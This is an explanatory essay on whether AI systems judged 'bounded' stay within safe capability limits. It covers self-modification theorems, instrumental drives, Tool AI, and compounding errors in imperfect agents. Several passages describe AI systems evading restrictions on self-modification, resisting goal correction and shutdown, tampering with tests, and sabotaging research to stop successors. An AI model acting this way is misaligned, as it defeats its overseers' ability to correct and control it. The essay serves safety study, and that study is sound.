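# Do bounded AI systems stay bounded? How a system judged safe could drift into catastrophic risk

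## What does it mean for an AI system to be bounded, and to stay bounded?

An AI system is bounded if its possible effects are limited enough, and stoppable enough, to rule out unacceptable damage. A chess program is bounded because no sequence of chess moves can do anyone much harm. Boundedness is harder to judge for systems strong enough to be very useful, in medicine or engineering for example, because they may also be strong enough to be dangerous. Much work on making such systems safe aims at alignment, which means giving a system goals that people would endorse. A bounded system can have goals that are mistaken, or even hostile to people, as long as it cannot cause unacceptable damage or people can stop it before it does.

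An assessment of a system's limits covers the system only as it was when assessed. Afterwards, developers retrain the model, users connect it to new software, and some systems store memories or rewrite their own instructions. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe this year may become capable of it next year, either because it has grown stronger or because it is now used where causing one takes less capability. Whether a system stays bounded is therefore a separate question from whether it was bounded when assessed, and the first proposal for bounded AI left it almost entirely open.

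### Effects without a known limit

The vocabulary comes from *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), in which Adam Shimi of the AI safety company Conjecture looked for what the various stories of AI catastrophe have in common. He observed that researchers disagreed about nearly every detail of how AI might go wrong but seemed to fear the same thing, which he called unbounded atomic optimization.

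Optimization, in his usage, is pushing the physical world toward a chosen set of states. It takes more optimization to hit a smaller target, reach a more distant state, or make a result more certain or lasting. "Unbounded" optimization is finite but has no known limit. People and institutions optimize all the time, but within limits that everyone roughly understands. For example, no emperor has made his will last for thousands of years. An engineer can size a buttress only if the load can be estimated to within a reasonable range.

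In distributed computing, an "atomic" operation is one that no other process can observe half done. Shimi uses the term for optimization that people cannot interrupt in practice, even if interrupting it is physically possible. He gives three reasons this can happen. First, computers act faster than their supervisors, and operators are tempted to remove supervision because it slows everything down. Second, competition leads developers to give up understanding their systems in exchange for performance, so nobody can tell what is happening while it happens. Third, stopping may require agreement across a whole economy, which is hard to reach even when events move slowly.

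A modest goal does not by itself limit what a system will do to achieve it. Shimi's example is a system told to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice what he assumed the country produced at the time. The system could reach that number without doing anything drastic. But if it must also make sure it reaches the number and stays there, it will use any spare power to make the output more certain and permanent, and the surest way to do that might be to rearrange much of the world around paperclips.

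This kind of danger requires both features. Laws reshape societies and breeders reshape animals, sometimes enormously, but gradually enough for people to change course. Shimi concedes that his picture assumes the problem is hard. Capability might instead rise slowly enough from one AI system to the next for people to adapt, though he doubts it. Slow drift within a system would likewise leave time to react, but only if somebody keeps measuring it.

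### The safe band

If the danger needs both features, a designer can try to leave one out. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, Mateusz supposes that the world will neither slow AI down nor learn in time to align arbitrarily strong systems. The proposal is to build systems that have large effects inside a chosen domain and tightly limited effects everywhere else. The limits are meant to hold even if the system schemes against them.

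An AI system can be described as a point in a space with one dimension for every capability it might have, such as chemistry, programming, persuasion or long-range planning. The point's coordinates are the system's capability profile. Beyond an upper threshold in this space, combinations of capabilities are enough for catastrophe. A lower threshold marks where systems become able to deliver a good part of the benefits that people hope to get from superintelligence. Mateusz calls the safe band between the two the Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities. Systems inside it would have spiked profiles, high on some dimensions and low on others. Because the danger comes from combinations of capabilities, the upper threshold is a surface rather than a single score. The safe level of skill in chemistry may depend on the system's skill in persuasion, and no single benchmark can show how close a system is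 to the threshold.

Mateusz conjectures that people can safely obtain the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that remain confined to this band. Even if the band exists, it could be useless if systems placed in it did not stay there.

The evidence offered for the conjecture is mostly that an AI system can be strong in one capability and weak in another. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 model answered doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally, and it did worse than an older model on some language tasks. Newer models have long since overtaken these, and Mateusz already doubted that such gaps would last. AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example because its narrowness comes from its design rather than from a weakness that the next model might lack. Against the conjecture, Mateusz notes that people who are good at one kind of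 mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a common core of intelligence that might be hard to confine to one domain. Dyslexia and dyscalculia show that a person can still have difficulty with one ability and not others. It is unsettled whether capabilities can be separated in machines as much as the proposal requires.

Because nobody can locate the upper edge exactly, the proposal adds a second layer of protection, interruptibility, which is people's ability to notice, pause, stop or reverse what a system does before the damage becomes unacceptable. It matters most in the upper part of the band, where a system could start something harmful but people could still stop it. Mateusz expects weak systems to be easier to stop than strong ones, and infers that a limit on capability brings some interruptibility with it. But if weakness is what makes a system stoppable, a rise in capability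 can weaken both layers at once, leaving interruptibility least dependable when the capability limit has failed.

Mateusz describes a system by how limited and how interruptible its effects are, both inside and outside its domain. A system counts as bounded if this description is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The bounds should be stricter outside the domain, where people have less control, and effects inside the domain should have no way to leak out. The designer also has to understand the domain. Mateusz therefore excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, because the possible harm is large and understanding is poor, but allows automating subtasks that people can reliably check.

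### A laboratory assistant

One of the worked examples is an assistant that searches for new drugs. It reads the scientific literature and the internet, chooses where a computer search through possible molecules should begin, and designs and runs tests on the candidates in glassware or on organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs). It could start a reaction that wrecks equipment, or search too aggressively and settle on a compound that scores well in every test but is disastrous in patients.

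The required capabilities follow from the job: understanding the relevant papers, competent browsing, turning what it reads into a chemical search, designing experiments and correcting faults as they run. Two kinds of capability are forbidden. The assistant must not be good at modelling human psychology and social life, which would help it persuade people, and it must not have the computer engineering skills to copy itself or to smuggle itself out onto other machines. Sorted into the four cells, these restrictions and the accompanying safety measures look roughly like this:

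| | Limits on effects | Ways to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | Tests only in glassware, on organoids or on simulated organs; the search favours drugs similar to ones already tested | A trustworthy person or a non-AI program assesses every experiment before it runs |
| Outside the laboratory | No skill at persuasion, self-copying or escape | Long animal and human trials before a drug reaches the public |

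A system that can search for molecules that heal can probably also search for molecules that poison, and nothing on the forbidden list rules that out. Mateusz counts medical research among the high-risk domains, where the capabilities that bring great benefit are hard to separate from those that do great damage. In such a domain, incapacity alone cannot make a system safe. The assistant is safe inside the laboratory largely because somebody reads each proposed experiment, which puts it in the upper part of the band, where safety depends on interruption.

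Another of the examples, a programming agent, has the same difficulty to a greater degree. Mateusz requires the agent to be skilled in software engineering and unable to introduce security holes deliberately. But a programmer who knows how to avoid security holes also knows how to create them.

### Staying inside the band

Stability comes up only in the proposal's list of open questions, and its definition is in a footnote. Mateusz asks how likely a system "comfortably" within the safe band is to cross the upper bound into catastrophic risk, and divides the possible causes into internal and external. The internal causes are self-modification, in which the system changes what governs its later behaviour, and the more mundane case of becoming more capable through learning. The external causes are people modifying the system, and changes in its domain or context after which the capability bounds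 and the means of interruption no longer apply.

"Comfortably" suggests a margin between the system's measured capability and the upper edge. A wide margin helps but does not make a system stable. A single upgrade may bring a system from far below the edge up to it, while a system already close to the edge may stay there for years because nothing about it changes.

Whether a system stays bounded depends heavily on the time period, which the footnote doesn't give. If a system has a 1 percent chance of leaving the band each month, the chance that it is still inside is about 89 percent after a year (0.99 to the twelfth power) and about 55 percent after five years. A risk that looks negligible at each monthly review can therefore grow to close to 50 percent over the working life of industrial equipment.

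It is as useful to classify changes by what changed as by whether their cause was internal or external. Let *c* be the system's capability profile, and let *D*(*s*) be the set of profiles that could cause a catastrophe in setting *s*. At the start, *c* lies outside *D*(*s*). The system may then change so that *c* falls inside *D*(*s*). For example, the laboratory assistant may learn from thousands of experiments, or its owners may replace the underlying model with one that happens to be persuasive. Alternatively, *c* may stay the same while the setting changes, so that *D*(*s*) grows to include *c*. If the same assistant is moved to a building that stores dangerous pathogens, its old skills can do new harm.

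The remaining possibility is that *c* and *D*(*s*) stay the same but people lose the ability to stop the system. A system in the upper part of the band is acceptable only while they can stop it. For example, the assistant's reviewers might face five hundred proposals a day and start approving them unread. No test of the assistant would detect this, because only the reviewers' behavior has changed.

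A system can also, in one sense, stop being bounded without changing. Mateusz calls a system unbounded if people cannot put a *justified* upper bound on its capabilities that is low enough to exclude catastrophe, which fits Shimi's "without a known limit". That justification can be lost if researchers discover that a test everyone relied on misses half of what models can do. The systems that passed it would be no more dangerous than before, but their owners would no longer know that they are bounded.

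### The model, the whole system, and how it behaves

A capability measurement applies only to what was tested, and testers often test the wrong thing. A model is a trained network, and its weights are the numbers inside it that determine its outputs. People usually deploy a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to act in steps, and often with filters and human overseers as well. Mateusz calls this the joint system and points out that its profile can be wider than the model's, when a scaffold lets the model act, or narrower, when somebody monitors its reasoning for signs of trouble, or both at once along different dimensions. The effects that matter are the joint system's, so a system can leave the band even if its model's weights are frozen. Restrictions added from outside the model work only while the model is too weak, in the relevant respects,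 to get around them.

What a system can do is also different from what it tends to do, though the two are easily confused in practice. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign, lists capabilities and propensities separately. The capabilities include offensive hacking, evading human oversight and learning new tasks. The propensities include a tendency to use capabilities harmfully and resistance to having one's goals changed. A separate heading covers what surrounds the model, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight and how easily an adversary can remove its guardrails.

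Suppose a model has the knowledge to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain how. Someone then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of data, and afterwards it gives the explanation. Its behaviour has become much worse, but its knowledge of chemistry and its position in the capability space have not changed. If that knowledge was enough for catastrophe, the model was never in the safe band, and its refusals only made it seem to be. If the knowledge was not enough, the loss of refusals is bad but not catastrophic, and the bound has held.

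Many experiments on how AI systems change count refusals before and after the change, because refusals are easy to count. A fall in refusals shows a loss of safe behaviour, but it is not by itself evidence of a rise in capability, and treating it as such overstates how often systems drift upward. The distinction is somewhat less clear for the joint system, because removing refusals can let a user obtain things from the system that were out of reach before. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* addresses this by having developers assess versions of a model with few or no safeguards alongside the protected ones, and by asking them to elicit the full range of what a model can probably be made to do. A margin measured this way does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

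### Corrigibility and Tool AI

The first reader to comment on the Bounded AI post asked whether this was just corrigibility, the older project of building systems that accept correction and shutdown and keep that disposition as they change. Mateusz replied that bounded systems are not powerful enough to need to be fully corrigible. That is a fair answer for a system that stays in the safe band, but a weaker one for a system that drifts above it, which would then lack the disposition its designers thought it could do without. The commenter also argued that people had pursued corrigibility with limited systems in mind, and that nobody yet knows how to get very good reasoning in a narrow domain without good reasoning in general. The second argument challenges the conjecture itself, and the exchange did not settle it.

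*Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* proposes that a thing is corrigible exactly insofar as it is useful to think of it as a tool, such as a screwdriver. The idea that advanced AI could simply be a tool is older than corrigibility. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. Both a tool and an agent begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and a person decides what to do.

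Karnofsky also suggested two ways a tool could change. It could improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and yield another tool. People could also give it more freedom to collect data over time, dropping particular steps of human review once these had proved reliable. The second suggestion is sensible engineering, but it is also how a tool turns into something else through a series of reasonable steps. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reported routinely starting with a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, allowing it to act with as little human input as possible.

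Answering for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even an instruction to only make suggestions has to be turned into mathematics, which can go wrong much as an agent's can. He also argued that having a person review a machine's plans doesn't help if the person cannot check them. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, its users may have to take the prediction on faith. The same objection applies to the laboratory assistant, because its reviewers can judge whether an experiment is safe to run more easily than whether the drug will be safe to take. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that relying on tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium" because agents outperform them.

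Despite criticism of the idea, Aguirre (2025) revived it in *Keep the Future Human* in a form close to Bounded AI, asking developers to avoid systems that are at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he also asks for guarantees, which he defines as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. A guarantee of stability would therefore give the probability that a given system leaves the safe band within a given period, with evidence or arguments to support it. The Bounded AI proposal does not provide such a guarantee.

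Mateusz sums up three problems with Tool AI. People who want more done have reason to break the rule against agents, or to exploit its vagueness while technically complying, and a sufficiently capable system pursuing its user's goals may have reason to make itself into an agent. Bounded AI is supposed to ease all three problems by allowing agency from the start, within a narrow domain. This is plausible for the users, since someone who already has a competent agent for drug discovery has less need to get around the rule. It is less clear why it would work for the system, which might still do better at its task with more computing power, more data or more freedom to act than its designers allowed.

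## Would a bounded system have reason to change itself?

The laboratory assistant would probably find more drugs if it had faster code, a bigger computer, or more skill at persuading funders to pay for them. It doesn't need a separate goal of becoming stronger, because strength helps with the goal it already has. Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He also argued that a system improving itself would take great care to keep its goals, and most of the later mathematics concerns that second, more reassuring claim. But a bounded system is safe because of its limits, and it could remove those limits while keeping its goals intact.

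### Better means to the same end

Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. His argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, or on whether the system runs on neural networks or hand-written rules. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that plays chess. Once the robot is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm improves every game the robot plays from then on, so one such change can be worth more than many good moves.

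Self-modification is also risky for the robot, for the same reason. An edit that subtly altered its goals would make it play badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study their own workings before changing them. He also expects them to write their goals down as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. He expects them to protect that function because a system that stopped maximizing it would almost certainly get a lower score on it.

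He allows three exceptions. A system might have the odd goal of having a different utility function. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage. Or it might add a preference for retaliating even when that leaves it worse off, and show its rivals this change so that they believe its threats. He thinks the first two are unlikely in practice.

*AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* lists self-improvement and goal preservation as separate instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help achieve other goals. Suppose the laboratory assistant aims only to produce effective drugs and gives itself the skill to persuade people. Its goal stays the same, but its capability profile moves toward the upper edge of the safe band. Goal preservation would protect the assistant's limits only if they were part of its goal. In Mateusz's proposal, most of the limits are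 missing skills and outside restrictions, which the assistant has no reason to value.

Omohundro thought such restrictions were hopeless against a powerful system. If the operating system blocks the AI's access to its own code, the AI has a new problem to solve. If its designers give it a revulsion against altering itself, it can build a second program to do the forbidden work, or run improved code in a layer on top of the untouched original. But a bounded system may have a reason to get around a barrier and still be too weak to do so, for as long as its margin lasts.

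He calls the drives tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Several recent works give reasons to doubt that the tendencies are as strong as people often assume. *The Veto Variable (2026)* summarizes an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if an agent's basic desires are picked at random, they make some choices more likely but guarantee none. These biases include one toward keeping its desires and one toward choices that leave more options open later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* points out that an agent may have many goals, so showing that self-preservation serves one of them does not show that it serves the whole set. The same goes for self-improvement, since an assistant with a budget and a deadline may do better to work on its task than to rewrite its search code.

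*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* adds that an agent may value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause an existential catastrophe. This is less reassuring for a system near the edge of the band, because even a mild tendency to improve itself might move it outside.

### A chess player that can rewrite itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated the claim about goals mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They found that it holds for one way of building an agent and fails for two others.

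In the standard model, an agent takes an action at each time step and then receives an observation. Its policy, π, picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Its utility function, *u*, scores each history between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects at all future steps, multiplying each by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay.

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving each action a second part. The agent chooses a pair, (*a*, π′) or (*a*, *u*′), where *a* affects the world and π′ or *u*′ becomes its policy or utility function at the next step. It can leave itself unchanged by choosing its current policy or utility function again. The agent can make essentially any modification at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real system could do.

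Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and gets back the state of the board and a reward, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won. The designer expects it to look for good moves. But the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

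Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. The calculation uses a utility function to score the future and a policy to predict the agent's later moves. The designer can choose the present or modified version of each. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent averages 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it no longer cares. In the formulas, E is the average over what the agent thinks may happen, and *V* is the value of everything after the present step.

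| Value function | Value of an action | Leave itself alone | Use the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′ + γ*V*(π)] | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | E[*u* + γ*V*(π)] | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | E[*u* + γ*V*(π′)] | 6 | 1.5 |

An agent that keeps playing can expect a discounted total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it expects the command to yield 1 per step, or 10 in total after discounting. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts that its later self would stop trying to win. It therefore expects 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for each later step, a discounted total of 1.5. This is less than 6, so it does not use the command.

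Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent always rates making the switch as its best option. Afterwards it has no reason to play chess. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it chooses arbitrarily and could wreck its own circuits. Designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they treat it as separate from the world it acts on.

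### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Suppose its first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value function with its original utility function. Let *h* be the history so far, let πₜ be whatever policy the agent has by then given itself, and let *Q*₁ be the value of an action by the original utility function. Then

*Q*₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)).

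The action that the current policy picks is as good, by the original goals, as the one the first policy would have picked. The proof works one step at a time. If the agent adopted a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation, its expected total would be lower than if it had kept the old one, so an optimal agent never adopts such a policy.

The result depends on the agent foreseeing what a modification will do to its later behaviour and judging that behaviour by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues assume the foresight, and call relaxing that assumption an important next step. The theorem also does not rule out every kind of cheating. An agent could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

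Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result. His agent never changes its policy if it changes only for a strict improvement and nothing outside it can read or rewrite its program. This shows that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of strict improvement and show that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications. They point out that Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, which may damage themselves.

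"Harmless" in this theorem means harmless to the original goal. The theorem also starts from an agent whose policy is already optimal, so no rewrite could make it perform better. A bounded system is weak at many things, and a rewrite that made it stronger could serve its present goals better. The reasoning that leads the realistic agent to reject the command would lead a limited agent to accept such an upgrade. Everitt and colleagues list faster computation as a modification that may be beneficial. Hibbard notes that an agent may alter its physical implementation, which his model leaves out, to gain computing resources and to observe and act on its environment better. For a system in the safe band, these could be the dangerous changes. A further problem is whether the guarantee about goals survives small errors in the agent's reasoning.

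The guarantee also means that if the designers specified the utility function wrongly and try to change it, the realistic agent will resist. If they built it to learn its goals gradually, it has reason to change itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop itself from exploring, because exploring lowers its expected score. For a bounded system, this weakens interruptibility.

### From tool to agent

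*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool in Karnofsky's sense, which leaves the choice to a person, might still change. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may well be to put the tool in charge. The tool can arrive at this answer without any ambition, just by searching widely and reporting the plan that scores highest.

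The argument applies to a planner whose search includes plans about itself, and it also requires someone to accept the plan. A route finder only ranks roads, so it cannot propose that it drive the car. A designer can therefore prevent this kind of change by keeping the planner's domain narrow, although a more useful planner is likely to search more widely.

Competition puts pressure on developers to turn tools into agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents are more intelligent than tools as well as more economically useful. An agent can choose which data to gather, how long to spend on a problem, and when to use an outside memory, a program or the internet, while a tool is limited to what its users give it. *45 Thoughts About Agents* reports that the length of coding task models can complete seems to have grown much faster after developers released the first reasoning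 model, which was roughly the first model trained as an agent. This evidence is suggestive, though other improvements may have contributed.

A system can become an agent and stay within the safe band. But an agent that can choose its own data and software is harder to keep within a narrow domain, because its designers no longer decide everything it learns or uses.

### Do limited reasoners become more rational?

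The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect rationality, which no actual machine has, but Omohundro expected imperfect systems to move toward it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off. Competitors can profit from such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only once someone is exploiting them. A system that can inspect itself could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and remove any that are easy to fix.

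Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, called the general idea the convergent rationality thesis. It holds that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, meaning that they increasingly choose actions for their consequences. Developers might try to limit a system by limiting its reasoning, for example by making it care only about the near future or by giving it a deliberately faulty picture of the world. If the thesis is true, such limits may weaken as the system improves.

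Krueger suspects that the strong version is wrong. A program learning to classify images as accurately as possible usually cannot reach 100 percent accuracy by making better predictions, but it could by tampering with the test so that every image belonged to one class. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs do not do this even when they can. There may be limits that self-improvement approaches but never crosses, much as repeatedly adding one to a finite number always gives another finite number. On this view, rationality is more or less a design choice.

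A commenter on the post gave an example for the opposite view: an agent that is rational except that its makers have hard-wired it to believe that 51 is prime. When the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to hard-wire the belief again, because it expects any competent system to discover for itself that 51 is prime. The successor instead discovers that 51 is 3 times 17, so the flaw disappears even though nobody set out to remove it. If a bounded system's limits include a blind spot of this kind, it may last only until the system builds a successor.

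A system can also get around a limit without modifying itself. Another commenter recalled a simulated robot that had its memory periodically wiped and stored information in the position of its arms.

Neither side has much evidence. A designer whose safety case depends on a flaw in the system's reasoning therefore needs good reason to think that this particular flaw will last. Examples of learning programs that have behaved safely so far are weak evidence that it will.

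### Fear of a successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the usual case for fearing AI and extends it to AI systems themselves. If people have reason to fear a more capable machine with different goals, so does an AI that is considering whether to build one. Salib uses "fear" as a metaphor, since the argument requires only that the system acts to protect its goals.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI. If it gives the new AI a different goal, such as collecting steel, the new AI may take apart the hardware its maker runs on. If it copies its own goal, the new AI may get credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, so the two would compete. The first AI might instead have both systems share a single objective function, the formula that training rewards them for satisfying, or it might retrain itself.

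Salib argues that even this can fail, because a system may learn to pursue something that only accompanied the reward in training. Researchers trained one AI to open chests with keys in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When they put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, the paperclip AI may have come to value bending metal, while its retrained version may come to value casting it. The retrained version would then be a failure by the original's standards, no matter how many paperclips it made.

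An AI's response to this danger depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving AI, recognizing the danger, and giving a successor its own goals. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest and passing on goals the hardest, because most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If so, an AI would see the danger before it could remove it, and would hold off on improving AI. He predicts progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", though people might push ahead regardless.

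Salib's AI resembles the realistic agent, except that it cannot predict how an upgrade will affect its goals, so each upgrade is a risk. Suppose its future is worth 6 without an upgrade, 9 if the upgrade works and leaves its goals intact, and 0 if the upgrade changes them. It should upgrade only if the chance that its goals survive is above two thirds.

Small edits are a safer bet. Retraining billions of weights may well change a system's goals, but adding a faster search routine or a file of useful notes leaves the weights unchanged, and the system can undo the edit if it goes wrong. If failure leaves the future worth 5.9 and success raises it to only 6.1, the edit is worth making at anything better than even odds. Salib himself describes faster hardware as a relatively limited and low-risk form of self-improvement. He adds that a much faster system might develop new priorities, and that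 getting the hardware might require building a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. However, a system that can rent computers doesn't need a factory. A cautious system might therefore avoid retraining but still accept new tools, notes and computing power, which can be enough to take the joint system out of the safe band.

The argument is strongest when an AI's goals refer to the AI itself, though it does not require the AI to value its survival for its own sake. An AI that aims to bend metal *itself* can no longer achieve that goal once a successor takes over. If it aims only for someone to find good drugs, it might hand over to a better system with the same aim, and Salib grants something close to this in a footnote. He expects most goals to refer to the system itself, because training usually rewards a system for what it does. That is plausible, though his own account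 of learned goals gives reason to doubt that they will match the reward so closely.

Salib's argument does not cover systems with no model of their own goals. He warns that people might use such systems to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger. His ordering of the three abilities assumes that capability rises along roughly one scale, so that a system good enough to do advanced machine learning research already understands how agents' goals can conflict. But Bounded AI depends on spiked profiles, in which a system is strong in some abilities and weak in others, and its laboratory assistant is supposed to be bad at modelling minds. A system strong in engineering but weak at reasoning about other agents might improve itself without noticing any danger.

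An AI also has less reason to avoid changing itself if it can check whether its successor shares its goals. Salib replies that learned goals are spread across billions of weights in a form nobody can read, so an AI would find this check about as hard as people do. His reply is good for a retrained network but much weaker for a change to code, instructions or tools, which the system can read, test on old tasks and reverse. He also argues that if AIs could easily align their successors, people could probably align AI too. But checking small edits is a much more limited ability than aligning a successor, and it would still remove much of the AI's reason for caution.

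Where the fear does hold, it may create a different problem by leading AIs to resist human control. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop people from building stronger ones by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He presents this as a way they might save humanity from superintelligence, but it would also mean that the AIs' capabilities stayed the same because people had lost control over them.

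### Language models

Developers train a language model to predict text, and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems, but they do not write a utility function into it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no realistic training produces a model that exactly satisfies its training objective. A network of finite size cannot exactly represent the ideal solution, the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and training stops before it finds the best weights. Any one of these errors is enough to make the model fall short of the objective. The theorems about hedonistic and realistic agents assume exact maximizers, so they do not apply directly to language models.

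Language models may still tend to become stronger. Maier and colleagues expect strong optimization for performance and autonomy to favour systems that keep themselves running, improve their capabilities and resist correction, because these behaviours open up more ways to score well. On their argument, training can select for such systems without anyone having programmed a goal.

The case for self-improvement applies more directly once someone puts a model in a scaffold and gives it a long task. The agent may then install a tool or obtain more computing power to help with the next step. *Instrumental Choices (2026)* tests whether language-model agents resist shutdown or acquire resources as shortcuts to completing a task, even when this violates important instructions from users. An agent may have no reason to take such steps once the task ends, but the tools it installed and the notes it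 saved can remain.

Like the ignorant agent, a language-model agent that edits its instruction file to finish its current task may take no account of how the new text will affect its behaviour later. Finding out how often this happens will take experiments on agents that update themselves.

Salib reports that GPT-4 could readily explain why one AI might fear another. But a model that can explain an argument will not necessarily act on it, and it is unclear whether today's models have lasting goals that a successor could threaten. The pressure to turn tools into agents applies most clearly to current models because it acts on developers, who have already trained models to work in steps and connected them to tools.

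## Do small errors grow when a system rewrites itself?

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, but their proof assumes that it always picks the best available action, which no real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that the effect of small imperfections depends on their kind. If an agent has slightly wrong information, its worst-case loss stays the same however often it rewrites itself, but if it makes slightly poor decisions, the loss can grow exponentially until nothing of value is left.

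### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues keep the earlier model, in which an agent chooses its next policy along with each action. The agent earns at most 1 per step and discounts the future by γ, so its expected total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). They add small flaws to this model, most of them measured by a number ε.

An ε-optimizer has the right goals and correct beliefs about the world, but the action it picks may be worth up to ε less than the best one. The other three agents choose perfectly, but from wrong information. An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that is off by up to ε at any step. An ε-ignorant agent may be off by up to ε in the probability it gives to any possible outcome of its next observation. An ε-impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*, so it cares too little about the future.

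The table gives the most each agent can lose from step *t* onward, valued at step *t* rather than discounted back to the start.

| Agent | Worst-case loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at the start, 10 from step 67 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.7 |
| ε-impatient | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂γ | about 8.5 if γ* = 0.95 |

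With γ at 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10. The ε-optimizer's possible loss starts at 0.01, grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 after about 67 steps. The misaligned agent's possible loss starts at 0.2 and is the same a thousand steps later. But a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. The impatient agent in the table may lose 8.5 out of a possible 20 from the beginning.

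### Why poor decisions compound

Discounting makes a loss far in the future look small at the start. Suppose the policy running at step *t* will lose δ from then on. At step 1, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1)δ. An agent that is accurate to within ε can overlook it whenever γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), and the loss is no longer discounted when step *t* arrives.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It has two actions, one earning 1 and the other earning 0, and at every step it hands control to the next policy in a long chain. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies choose the good action and all later ones choose the bad action, so the agent earns nothing from step 67 onward. Discounted to step 1, however, this loss is only about 0.0095, which is less than the 0.01 by which the agent's choices may fall short.

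The error does not build up in the three misinformed agents because they choose perfectly by standards that stay the same. At every step, such an agent rejects any successor that would do worse by its slightly wrong standards. Setting ε to zero for the optimizer recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, except that the equality holds with probability 1 rather than in every conceivable case.

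Making the agent ten times as accurate delays the failure by only about 22 steps. Raising γ helps more. With γ at 0.99, the bound takes about 917 steps to reach its maximum, which is then 100. The loss would not matter to designers who really cared so little about later steps. But designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and in that case Tětek and colleagues consider self-modification a serious problem.

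The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe. An agent could switch to a policy that behaves disastrously after one very rare observation and well otherwise. Its expected loss would be tiny, but it could lose almost everything at once if that observation occurred.

### How much depends on the assumptions

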